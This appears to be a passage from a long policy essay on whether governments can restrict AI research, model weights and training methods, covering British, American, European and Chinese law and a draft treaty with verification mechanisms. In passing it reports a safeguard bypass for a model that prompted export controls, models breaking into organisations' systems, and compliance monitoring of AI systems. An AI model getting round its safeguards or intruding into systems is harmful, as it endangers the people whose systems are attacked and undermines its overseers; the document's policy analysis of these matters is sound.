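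### A British ban on certain AI tools

Britain has already legislated against a kind of AI file. In February 2025 the government announced that it would be the first in the world to ban AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images, according to the Home Office's *Britain's leading the way protecting children from online predators*. The images were spreading quickly. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation had found 3,512 of them on a single dark-web site in 30 days. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives 426 reports of such material in 2025, up from 199 in 2024. A report can cover many images, and neither the image count nor the report count measures how many people have the tools.

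Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", punishable by up to five years in prison. The term covers programs, electronic information and services, so it could include a model's weights. Other sections create matching offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Someone who receives an unsolicited tool has a defence if they get rid of it within a reasonable time. A hosting company avoids liability if it did not know what a user had stored and removes it promptly after finding out.

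The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, when the government's official text still marked it as "prospective". Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it starts only when a minister chooses a date. A summary by the law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force*, lists "image generators" among the offences that have started, but places them under intimate-image abuse, so this may be a different offence. There is no evidence yet, therefore, of how well the ban works.

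A ban on possession can also obstruct people trying to prevent harm. The science department explained that AI developers could not test whether their models would produce abuse images, because creating one, even for a test, was a crime. The Act therefore lets ministers authorise testing. It will also allow approved organisations to possess the banned generators for purposes such as finding out what they can do, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. A government that banned an AI algorithm would need a similar exception for safety researchers, and each researcher given access could leak the algorithm.

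The definition depends on purpose. A general image model is legal even though an offender could adapt it, but a version "made or adapted" to produce abuse images is illegal. Prosecutors can often prove that purpose from the material used to adapt the model, the file's name or the way its maker advertised it. A general method for training AI would provide no such evidence, because the same few pages would describe how to build both a medical assistant and a dangerous system.

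## What may a government lawfully forbid?

The American government could probably restrict the release of a model's weights more easily than the publication of a training method, even though the method is easier to copy. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It covers scientific papers, and courts have extended it to some computer code, but no appeals court appears to have ruled on whether it covers weights.

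### Two professors and their code

The main cases arose from the encryption controls of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he developed Snuffle, an encryption method whose source code fills fewer than four printed pages. He also described it in a scientific paper and in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the code, the paper or the instructions, though it later exempted the paper.

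In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that source code also controls a machine. The majority replied that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, and that speech does not lose its protection just because it also has a function. Bernstein's Snuffle code suited this argument well because he had left out a component it needed to encrypt anything.

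The judges struck down the licence rules mainly because of their procedures. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy. They could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. The majority called its ruling narrow and said that much software surely is not expressive. Its reasoning leaves some room for a licensing law with clear criteria, deadlines and appeals, but the majority also warned that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

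Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He wrote that most people who obtain encryption code want to protect their messages and have no interest in reading the code, so exporting it is more like supplying a tool than speaking.

The ruling is not a precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules a few months later, and the larger panel never decided the matter.

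In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials said he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read. It added that national security can outweigh free speech, and that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rules would reduce them. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

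Neither court decided whether object code is speech. The Ninth Circuit expressed "no opinion" in a footnote, and the Sixth Circuit explained what object code is but ruled only on source code. Mark and Scher misread the Ninth Circuit as refusing to treat object code as speech, which matters because they go on to compare model weights to object code. In the DeCSS case, where the website had posted the program as both source and object code, the appeals court accepted that programs can merit some protection.

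### Stopping publication in advance

American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before anyone publishes it. Under a prior restraint, the public may never learn what the government suppressed or whether it had a good reason, whereas a person who is tried after publishing has at least put the information before the public.

The doctrine allows exceptions for national security. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court gave the example of a newspaper printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Only one other justice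 joined his opinion, but lower courts and scholars have treated those words as the test.

Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous research, but they concede that a scheme for classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint" and would have to pass this test. The government had seen what nuclear weapons do before it went to court over the hydrogen-bomb article in *The Progressive*, whereas in September 2025 nobody could point to comparable destruction by AI. Mark and Scher doubt that a court would accept a speculative risk, even of extinction, as grounds for a restraint, and they advise Congress to write the justification into the law.

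Each part of the test raises a different problem for AI. If a method could lead to an uncontrollable superintelligence, the damage would be irreparable. But it would not be immediate as long as using the method took thousands of chips and months of training. A judge could call it direct only by disregarding what other people must decide and do between publication and harm. Anthropic has disclosed that its models broke into three organisations' systems, which is evidence of real harm, but the harm came from running finished models, and nobody had published a dangerous method. A method that worked on a home computer would come closest to passing the test, but by the time the government could prove that it worked, somebody would already have built the system.

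Classifying information also does little by itself to stop its spread. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when the *New York Times* obtained them, and the government still needed a court order to block publication. Mark and Scher add that prosecuting a leak can force the government to reveal more secrets in open court, so officials often use internal discipline instead. Internal discipline doesn't work against a researcher who has never worked for the government.

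### Are weights speech?

The argument for treating weights differently from code is that engineers write, discuss and correct training programs, but nobody reads a trillion parameters to find out what another person thinks. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, had argued in Lawfare in April 2024 that weights function only as instructions for a machine. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also argues against First Amendment protection for weights.

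In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Opponents cited *Bernstein* and argued that a law discouraging companies from distributing weights would censor speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* called that criticism "quite weak". Its writers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy, which makes their agreement on the law a little more persuasive. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide whether the objection was right.

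Other writers expect the First Amendment to limit such laws. The Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, told the Commerce Department in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment constrains the government's power to restrict the publication of open models. Paradis (2024) thinks laws aimed at language models raise urgent constitutional questions. He draws on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which a majority of the Supreme Court said social media companies exercise protected editorial judgement when they select and arrange posts.

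In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) applies the same idea to companies that choose a model's training data, aims and safeguards. He also relies on the public's right to receive information regardless of its source.

The right to receive information applies better to a model's answers than to its weights, since a company can provide answers without releasing the weights. Defenders of open models could reply that people who hold the weights can get answers the company would have filtered out. The editorial argument has a different weakness, because a developer's choices leave traces in the weights but nobody can read those traces directly.

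Still, a rule that weights are never speech seems too broad. A researcher might publish a small model's weights to prove a claim about how models store facts, which is close to what Bernstein was doing with Snuffle. A company that releases a trillion parameters for customers to run would find it harder to say what they express. Since the Third Circuit's gun-file ruling in February 2026, a challenger in that circuit has had to explain what the weights express.

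### Licensing a model before release

A law could require developers to get a licence before they release a model, much as aircraft makers must get a new design certified. Even if weights or answers count as speech, Mark and Scher expect judges to review such a law less strictly than a ban on publishing research. This kind of law, which they call an "administrative" prior restraint, can be lawful if it sets clear standards, requires quick decisions, lets developers go to court, and makes the government justify each refusal. The Supreme Court developed most of these safeguards in a 1965 case about film censors in Maryland, and the encryption rules failed because they lacked them.

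How strictly a court reviews the licence law may depend on what the safety tests examine. American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content, which means the government must show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. A law that does not depend on content faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest, and the law need not be as narrowly tailored. Testing whether a model can break into a computer looks like a test of conduct, but testing whether it will write instructions for a biological weapon involves examining text, so a judge might apply strict scrutiny.

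Mark and Scher think a law could survive even strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which a human rights group wanted to teach two designated terrorist organisations how to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on such help without requiring proof that either organisation was about to attack. An open model could likewise help terrorists before anyone knew of a particular plot. But the ban in *Holder* covered only help coordinated with listed organisations, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently. This weakens the comparison, because a company that posts weights for anyone to download has not coordinated with anybody.

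Court decisions on ordinary software are more encouraging for regulators. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software, although he argued that code is speech. Mark and Scher list several such rulings, in which judges disagreed about whether software is speech but let the government regulate what it does. The cases do not support the claim in a LessWrong post, *The Open Weight Paradox*, that courts have consistently held code to be protected speech and that restraints on publishing it face strict scrutiny. *Bernstein* left the level of scrutiny open, and *Junger* discussed the intermediate standard.

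### Why Congress would have to act

No American agency has clear authority to classify AI research or license models. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political importance, and AI surely raises one. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

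In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make AI developers report on their largest models. Mark and Scher think the Act could support some demands for information but not a ban on releasing model weights, because Congress passed it to secure supplies for national defence. Nobody challenged Biden's order in court before President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so their view remains untested.

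New authority would not remove the delay in writing rules. Under the ordinary procedure, a White House office can take up to 90 days to review an important draft. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. Review and comment can therefore take up to 240 days for most important rules and 360 for the most complex, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Open-weight developers have recently needed about four months to match the best closed models, so a rule written for a particular closed model could take effect after an equally good open model was available to the public. Congress can shorten the process, and rules on military or foreign affairs are exempt from parts of it.

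### Narrower American tools

Several existing laws restrict dangerous or secret information without controlling a whole field, but each would fail to cover an important kind of AI disclosure.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it repeatedly. Inventors who obey can ask for compensation. Violating an order is punishable by up to two years in prison. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, some of them against private inventors who had no government funding.

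The government has used the Act to restrict an algorithm at least once. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had tried to patent. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. Inventors can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent. AI developers keep many methods as trade secrets and publish others, and American courts are reluctant to uphold patents on abstract algorithms.

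Trade-secret law protects the owner of a secret, who decides whether to keep it. The government used that law to prosecute Linwei Ding for taking Google's files, but Google could have published the same files without breaking it. The law therefore helps contain a dangerous method only if the company that owns it is careful to keep it secret.

In 1999 Congress passed another federal law, section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, on instructions for making bombs and weapons of mass destruction. It punishes people who teach or distribute these instructions if they intend somebody to use them for a federal crime of violence, or if they give them to a particular person who they know plans to use them that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. In 2020 Jarrett William Smith, a former soldier who had shared bomb-making instructions online, was sentenced to 30 months in prison under this law.

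The requirement of a guilty state of mind probably keeps section 842(p) constitutional. A chemistry teacher may say the same words as a terrorist's instructor without committing a crime. The law does not cover AI methods today, but Congress could extend it to them without threatening ordinary research. The extended law still would not apply to a researcher who published a dangerous method to win credit or warn others, even though malicious readers could use that paper just as well.

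Some critics of model regulation would rather punish harmful use. *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* (Ostrowski, 2024) argues that rules on development would concentrate power in a few large companies, and that the law should instead hold users liable for what they do with open models. Punishing harmful use raises few free-speech problems and works fairly well for fraud or fake sexual images, where the police can find the offender afterwards. It gives much less protection against a use that could cause a catastrophe the first time.

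### Publishing as a way round export controls

Export controls are the broadest American power over technical information. They require a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The Commerce Department also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so an American engineer may need a licence to explain a controlled process to a foreign colleague in the next office.

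The rules generally exempt published information, meaning technology or software that anyone can obtain and freely pass on. They also exempt research whose results the researchers are free to publish. These exemptions protect universities, but they also mean that someone who may need a licence to email a document to one engineer in Toronto can post it publicly without one, even though foreign governments can then read it. In the 1990s the government denied encryption software several of these exemptions, which is why Bernstein and Junger sued.

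The Biden administration applied export controls to model weights in January 2025. A new item on the control list, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in Europe's AI Act. It exempted every model whose weights were already public, however large. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks at the time. The item therefore placed no limit on companies that published their weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the wider rule containing the item and told officials not to enforce it.

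No general rule on weights appears to have replaced item 4E091, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that imposes a licence requirement on the recipient without a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and access to them. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreigner anywhere could use its Mythos and Fable models. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said it had no choice but to turn the new models off for everyone, including Americans.

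The government was concerned that a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards might let users find software vulnerabilities, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The Commerce Department authorised release to some trusted partners and ended the controls altogether on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter telling the company that a licence was "no longer required".

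The episode partly resolves the doubt about executive power. The government took two leading models off the market in a day with one letter, without waiting for Congress or public comments. But it could do so because one known company ran both models on computers it controlled. A similar letter to Mistral or DeepSeek would not have switched off any copies of a model whose weights the company had already released.

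It is also unclear whether the letter would have survived a serious challenge. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual requirements for rulemaking and judicial review. This helps the government act quickly, but the lack of review was one reason the government lost when it defended the encryption rules in *Bernstein*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had represented Bernstein, said the order raised the same constitutional concerns as the old encryption controls. It objected that other companies' models with similar abilities faced only a voluntary scheme that encourages developers to submit models for government testing 30 days before release. No court appears to have ruled on the order before it ended.

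Controlling access, unlike controlling weights, also raises the problem of how to regulate a model's answers. A foreign user who wants only one answer, such as a description of a software flaw, can get it without holding the weights. According to a Just Security article on export controls and model outputs, policymakers have largely failed to address this. A company can try to filter dangerous answers, but an export rule on outputs would have to specify which of millions of daily replies contain controlled technology.

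### European and Chinese rules

European courts have a weaker presumption against prior restraint than American courts do. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1991 on the case of *Spycatcher*, a memoir that Margaret Thatcher's government had tried to suppress. The court accepted that Britain could at first stop newspapers from printing the book's claims. But it found that Britain had violated free speech by keeping the ban after the book was published in the United States in July 1987, because the contents were no longer secret. A European government might therefore find it easier than an American one to stop the first publication of an AI method, but it would have a poor case for suppressing a method already available abroad.

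The European Union's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation controls exports of civilian items that have military uses. It keeps the exemptions for public information and basic research that Ron Fouchier's employer invoked over the bird flu paper. If judges read the basic research exemption as narrowly as the first Dutch court did, a practical AI method might not qualify. The Union's control list, as updated in 2025, had no entry for the weights of general AI models. National authorities can still require a licence for an unlisted item in some cases, such as when it may contribute to a weapon of mass destruction.

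The European Union's AI Act regulates the companies that supply models. It exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, and it does not forbid anyone to publish a training method. Suppliers of open models are exempt from some duties, such as preparing technical documents for regulators and customers, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open models lose this exemption if they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The supplier must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

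The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could end access in Europe to a model that runs on the supplier's computers, but for an open model it would affect only the supplier's own copy.

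China has controlled the export of particular AI techniques since August 2020, when it added them to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. The new entries covered several methods of processing speech and technology that recommends content to individuals by analysing data about them. At the time, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was under American pressure to sell the app's US business. ByteDance needed a Chinese licence to transfer its recommendation algorithm, which gave Beijing a say in any sale.

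The Chinese example shows that a state can put an algorithm on a control list and use the listing effectively against a known company. It is weaker evidence that a listing can stop an algorithm from spreading, because ByteDance wanted to keep its algorithm secret anyway, and a buyer would also have wanted the data and engineers that made it work. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best language models, with no public sign that the catalogue stopped them. The government has wide powers to censor publications, and Chinese courts do not strike down laws for violating free speech. The main limit on the government's controls on AI methods is its own interest in having Chinese models used abroad.

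### Conduct abroad

The United States claims more power outside its territory than most countries do. Its export rules can still apply when a controlled item moves from one foreign country to another, and the January 2025 rule would also have covered some weights that foreigners trained abroad on advanced chips. A foreign company that wants American chips, customers or bank accounts has reason to comply. But Washington has little influence over a researcher in another country who discovers a method independently and posts it on a local server. If what she did is legal where she lives, her government will normally refuse to extradite her.

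According to a Just Security article on competition with China, controls may still slow a foreign rival, especially if they cover the machines that make advanced chips. But they are unlikely to succeed when developers on every continent release, adapt and improve open models. Barnett and Scher treat an international agreement as central to any halt in dangerous AI development, but say researchers still have to determine how far across borders a halt must extend, and how soon.

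The American government could not easily keep its citizens from reading a foreign paper. In 1965, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The ruling rested on the addressees' right to receive their mail, so the foreign authors did not need constitutional rights of their own. An American could make the same argument about a training method published in China.

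## Could a ban on AI research work, and what would it cost?

A ban on AI research could delay a dangerous algorithm for decades if finding it takes the work of many people, but might not delay it at all if one small team can find it alone. Laws on publishing and copying matter only once somebody has the algorithm. A research ban would apply earlier, so it could succeed by stopping the work that produces the algorithm, or slowing it enough, without having to reach every copy of a file.

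Most of the argument's premises don't apply to a ban on AI research, because they describe an algorithm that already exists. If nobody has discovered the algorithm, it does no harm that it would be easy to copy and that its release couldn't be reversed. The premise about rediscovery still matters, since a researcher who ignores the ban could find the algorithm anyway, but this becomes less likely as fewer people look.

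Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a ban in *Why a research ban?*. They do not know whether today's AI is one breakthrough or five away from systems that can build their own smarter successors, so they want the search for those breakthroughs to stop. They expect illegal research to get far less academic funding, and think it would slow immensely if police pursued underground networks as seriously as they would pursue someone enriching uranium in a garage.

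Their figure of 99.9 percent of people deterred is only an assertion, and its practical effect depends on how many people could do the work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. They think that millions, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If one person in a thousand were not deterred, that would leave 5 of the company researchers, 70 of the conference attendees, or 10,000 out of ten million people with basic knowledge. The police could watch 5 people, but they would not know in advance which of the 10,000 had the skill to make a breakthrough, though most would not.

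### The draft treaty

Those estimates accompany a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections. The restrictions would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

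MIRI's *Summary* proposes limits under which anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP, about ten times what GPT-2 took. Above that, a developer would need approval and have to show inspectors the code and data. Nobody could use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model, or more than 10^23 on post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so repeating that training run would be illegal, though people could keep using existing models.

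To enforce these limits, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s within 120 days and put it in a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they were, and owners would keep their chips. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. The Technical Body would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Tracking them looks feasible because one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print them.

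Sixteen H100s, running at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster would therefore find it slow to train a forbidden model. But better methods would undermine this limit. Scher and colleagues adopt Ho's estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of sixteen after

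log(16)/log(3) ≈ 2.5 years.

The treaty would then have to cover single chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research, which they call "controversial and normally a bad idea". They also worry about sudden jumps, since Ho estimates that the transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A successful alternative to deep learning, the approach behind today's models, might need so little hardware that the chip controls would fail.

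### What the treaty would forbid

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four categories:

1. methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its abilities or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
2. methods for training AI across scattered machines outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on computing
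3. better ways of manufacturing AI chips
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A Research Controls division of the Technical Body, with a representative from each member country, would divide this research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and prohibited work. The division could redraw these categories, though the Executive Council could veto changes. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, would remain legal. The draft would allow restrictions on AI modelled on the brain, which Byrnes expects to need very little hardware.

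Scher and colleagues cite many precedents, including the born-secret rule for nuclear information, secrecy orders on patents and the licence rules for showing technology to foreigners. They also claim that American export rules prevented the wider private development and use of cryptography until 1996. This overstates the rules' effect, since PGP had spread abroad by 1991.

Two of the precedents date from the end of the Second World War, when British and American teams in the Alsos Mission captured German nuclear scientists and the United States hired German rocket engineers through Project Overcast. A victorious army could do this in a defeated country, but the treaty's members would have to control researchers at home and in rival countries. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a more useful model. It kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work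 so they had less reason to sell their skills. A research ban would leave thousands of AI researchers looking for other work, and a similar programme could make them more willing to comply.

Biologists have also restricted their own research. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, they agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out a few especially dangerous experiments and let most of the field continue. By contrast, Article VIII would stop most of the work that leading AI companies now do to improve their models.

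### Checking for forbidden research

In his June 2026 study of verification, Scher lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check compliance or make violations less likely.

| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review of papers before publication |
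| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of requests to AI systems |
| Limiting the spread of models and methods | 3 | Security for algorithms and data, limits on AI systems that can do research |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Governments already know how to use both. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, he prefers using software to review code and monitor what AI systems are doing, because it could protect trade secrets and refer only suspicious cases to a person.

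He also sees particular value in checking training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A group that had secretly made a discovery would then have trouble developing it on a large computer. This could matter a great deal if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable methods show their full benefit only at large scale.

International inspections have a less encouraging record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no country has ever done so. The draft AI treaty would require the Executive Council's consensus for such an inspection. While the United States and China were the council's only members, either could block an inspection of itself, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

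Scher expects a ban to reduce the total effort on frontier AI research to about 1 to 10 percent of its former level, as researchers fear prison and investors withdraw. He calls this estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on credible enforcement. Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 99.9 percent counts people rather than effort, but if everyone worked equally hard, Scher's estimate would leave ten to a hundred times as much research continuing as theirs.

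Scher also acknowledges that inspectors would effectively be unable to detect small clusters, and that algorithmic secrets are often "small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure". Securing today's methods would delay a secret project at first, but over time no one could be sure that it had not caught up. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need chips but few human experts, so there will be fewer people who might report it.

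### How much time would a ban buy?

The treaty's limit of sixteen chips gives a rough way to estimate the delay. With today's research effort, a single chip could do the work of sixteen after about 2.5 years. If progress slows in proportion to effort, a ban that cuts research effort to a tenth would stretch this to about 25 years.

But researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so losing 90 percent of them may slow progress by less than 90 percent. The third column of the table shows the pace if it is proportional to the square root of effort, in which case a tenth of the effort gives 32 percent of the pace.

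The last column covers a different kind of discovery. Suppose that each of 100 small teams could find a dangerous method without help, and that each ignores the ban with probability f, independently of the others. The chance that at least one team continues is

1 − (1 − f)^100.

If a team continues at full speed, it may finish as soon as it would have without the ban.

| Share of effort or teams remaining | Years until one chip matches sixteen, if pace is proportional to effort | Years, if pace falls with the square root | Chance that at least one of 100 teams continues |
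|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 10% | 25 | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 250 | 25 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,500 | 80 | 10% |

A ban that stops 99 percent of the work causes a delay of decades or centuries in one case, and in the other probably fails to stop every capable team. These figures are based on the assumption that enforcement never weakens and nothing else changes. Something else would probably end the ban before the longest delays had passed. The last column is also calculated as if the ban deterred teams at random. In reality, the most determined teams would be the most likely to continue, though they would have to work without new papers from everyone else.

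Real discoveries can depend on both a small team and a large body of earlier research. Eight people with very little computing invented the transformer, but they built on years of published work by many others. A ban would reduce new research of this kind, but existing publications would remain available. It would therefore delay a dangerous method longer if several major steps remained than if only one good idea were missing.

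AI systems that do research could cancel much of the delay. If each member of the remaining 1 percent had AI systems that did the work of 99 colleagues, total effort would return to its old level. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, a family of encryption methods, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The company also said in October that Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits, with a program checking each attempt and no human input between rounds.

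Scher and colleagues designed their treaty mainly to control the training of new models. In August 2025, it was not obvious to them that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence themselves. The events of 2026 have weakened that assumption. A treaty signed now might also have to control what people do with existing models, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be.

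### What the ban would cost

Researchers would need to know what they may study, but much of Article VIII depends on the words "significantly" and "dramatically". A better way to train a medical model might also improve general-purpose ones. Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict, and his study leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. Barnett and colleagues rate readiness to define and prohibit dangerous algorithmic research as "medium".

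Scher and colleagues would have the Research Controls division answer researchers' questions. This would help researchers who asked before starting a project, but universities might still drop lawful research to avoid the risk of prosecution. American biologists had a similar problem with the 2025 gain-of-function order.

The ban would also stop some work that makes AI safer. Researchers need advanced models to study how such models deceive people or resist control. Defenders would have to use existing models to look for software flaws, while anyone who secretly built a better one could use it to attack. The treaty would let the Technical Body authorise specialised training for narrow safety or medical purposes, but someone would have to decide which projects qualified.

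Some AI developers hope that AI systems will solve alignment. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve it, or too untrustworthy to try, and that relying on them would be an irresponsible gamble. They also expect at least one new technology to be catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. If they are right, the loss of defensive research matters less than the time gained. But nobody has shown that a ban would give safety researchers enough to work with, and their progress might slow too.

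Secrecy would make mistakes harder to find, as it probably did when biologists withheld the botulinum toxin's sequence. The Technical Body's tests of new AI models would be secret by default, so outsiders might not be able to check whether a banned method was dangerous.

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up America's technological lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. Two governments would hold vetoes over much of the world's AI research, and companies that already had strong models could keep selling them without new competitors. Scher and colleagues consider the alternative worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That should persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon, but for someone who doubts it is coming, the treaty creates dangerous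 new powers for very little benefit.

### Watching a few researchers or everybody

The treaty would allow American and Chinese officials to interview AI researchers, governments to track where those researchers work, and auditors to work inside high-risk organisations. Scher's list also includes monitoring software, secured workplaces and lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. He warns that, without safeguards, governments could use some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Barnett and colleagues describe such restrictions as a "significant expansion of international governmental authority". They see no technological obstacle to tracking key researchers, so laws would have to provide most of the protection against abuse.

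Bostrom considers a more extreme form of surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. In a large population, some people would use one, and police who mostly act after a crime would be too late.

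Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. He examines, as one possibility, a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or recommend building the panopticon, and he discusses how a tyrant could misuse it.

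A method that let anyone train a catastrophic AI at home would be a black ball. Supporters of a research ban can argue that it is better to monitor some thousands of researchers now than everybody's computers later. This is a good argument as long as the ban lasts and covers the people who matter. But the calculation suggests that if a tenth of today's research effort continued, governments would need to start monitoring single chips in 8 to 25 years. They might then have to monitor everyone else as well as the researchers.

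### Countries that refuse

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the treaty to cover every country.

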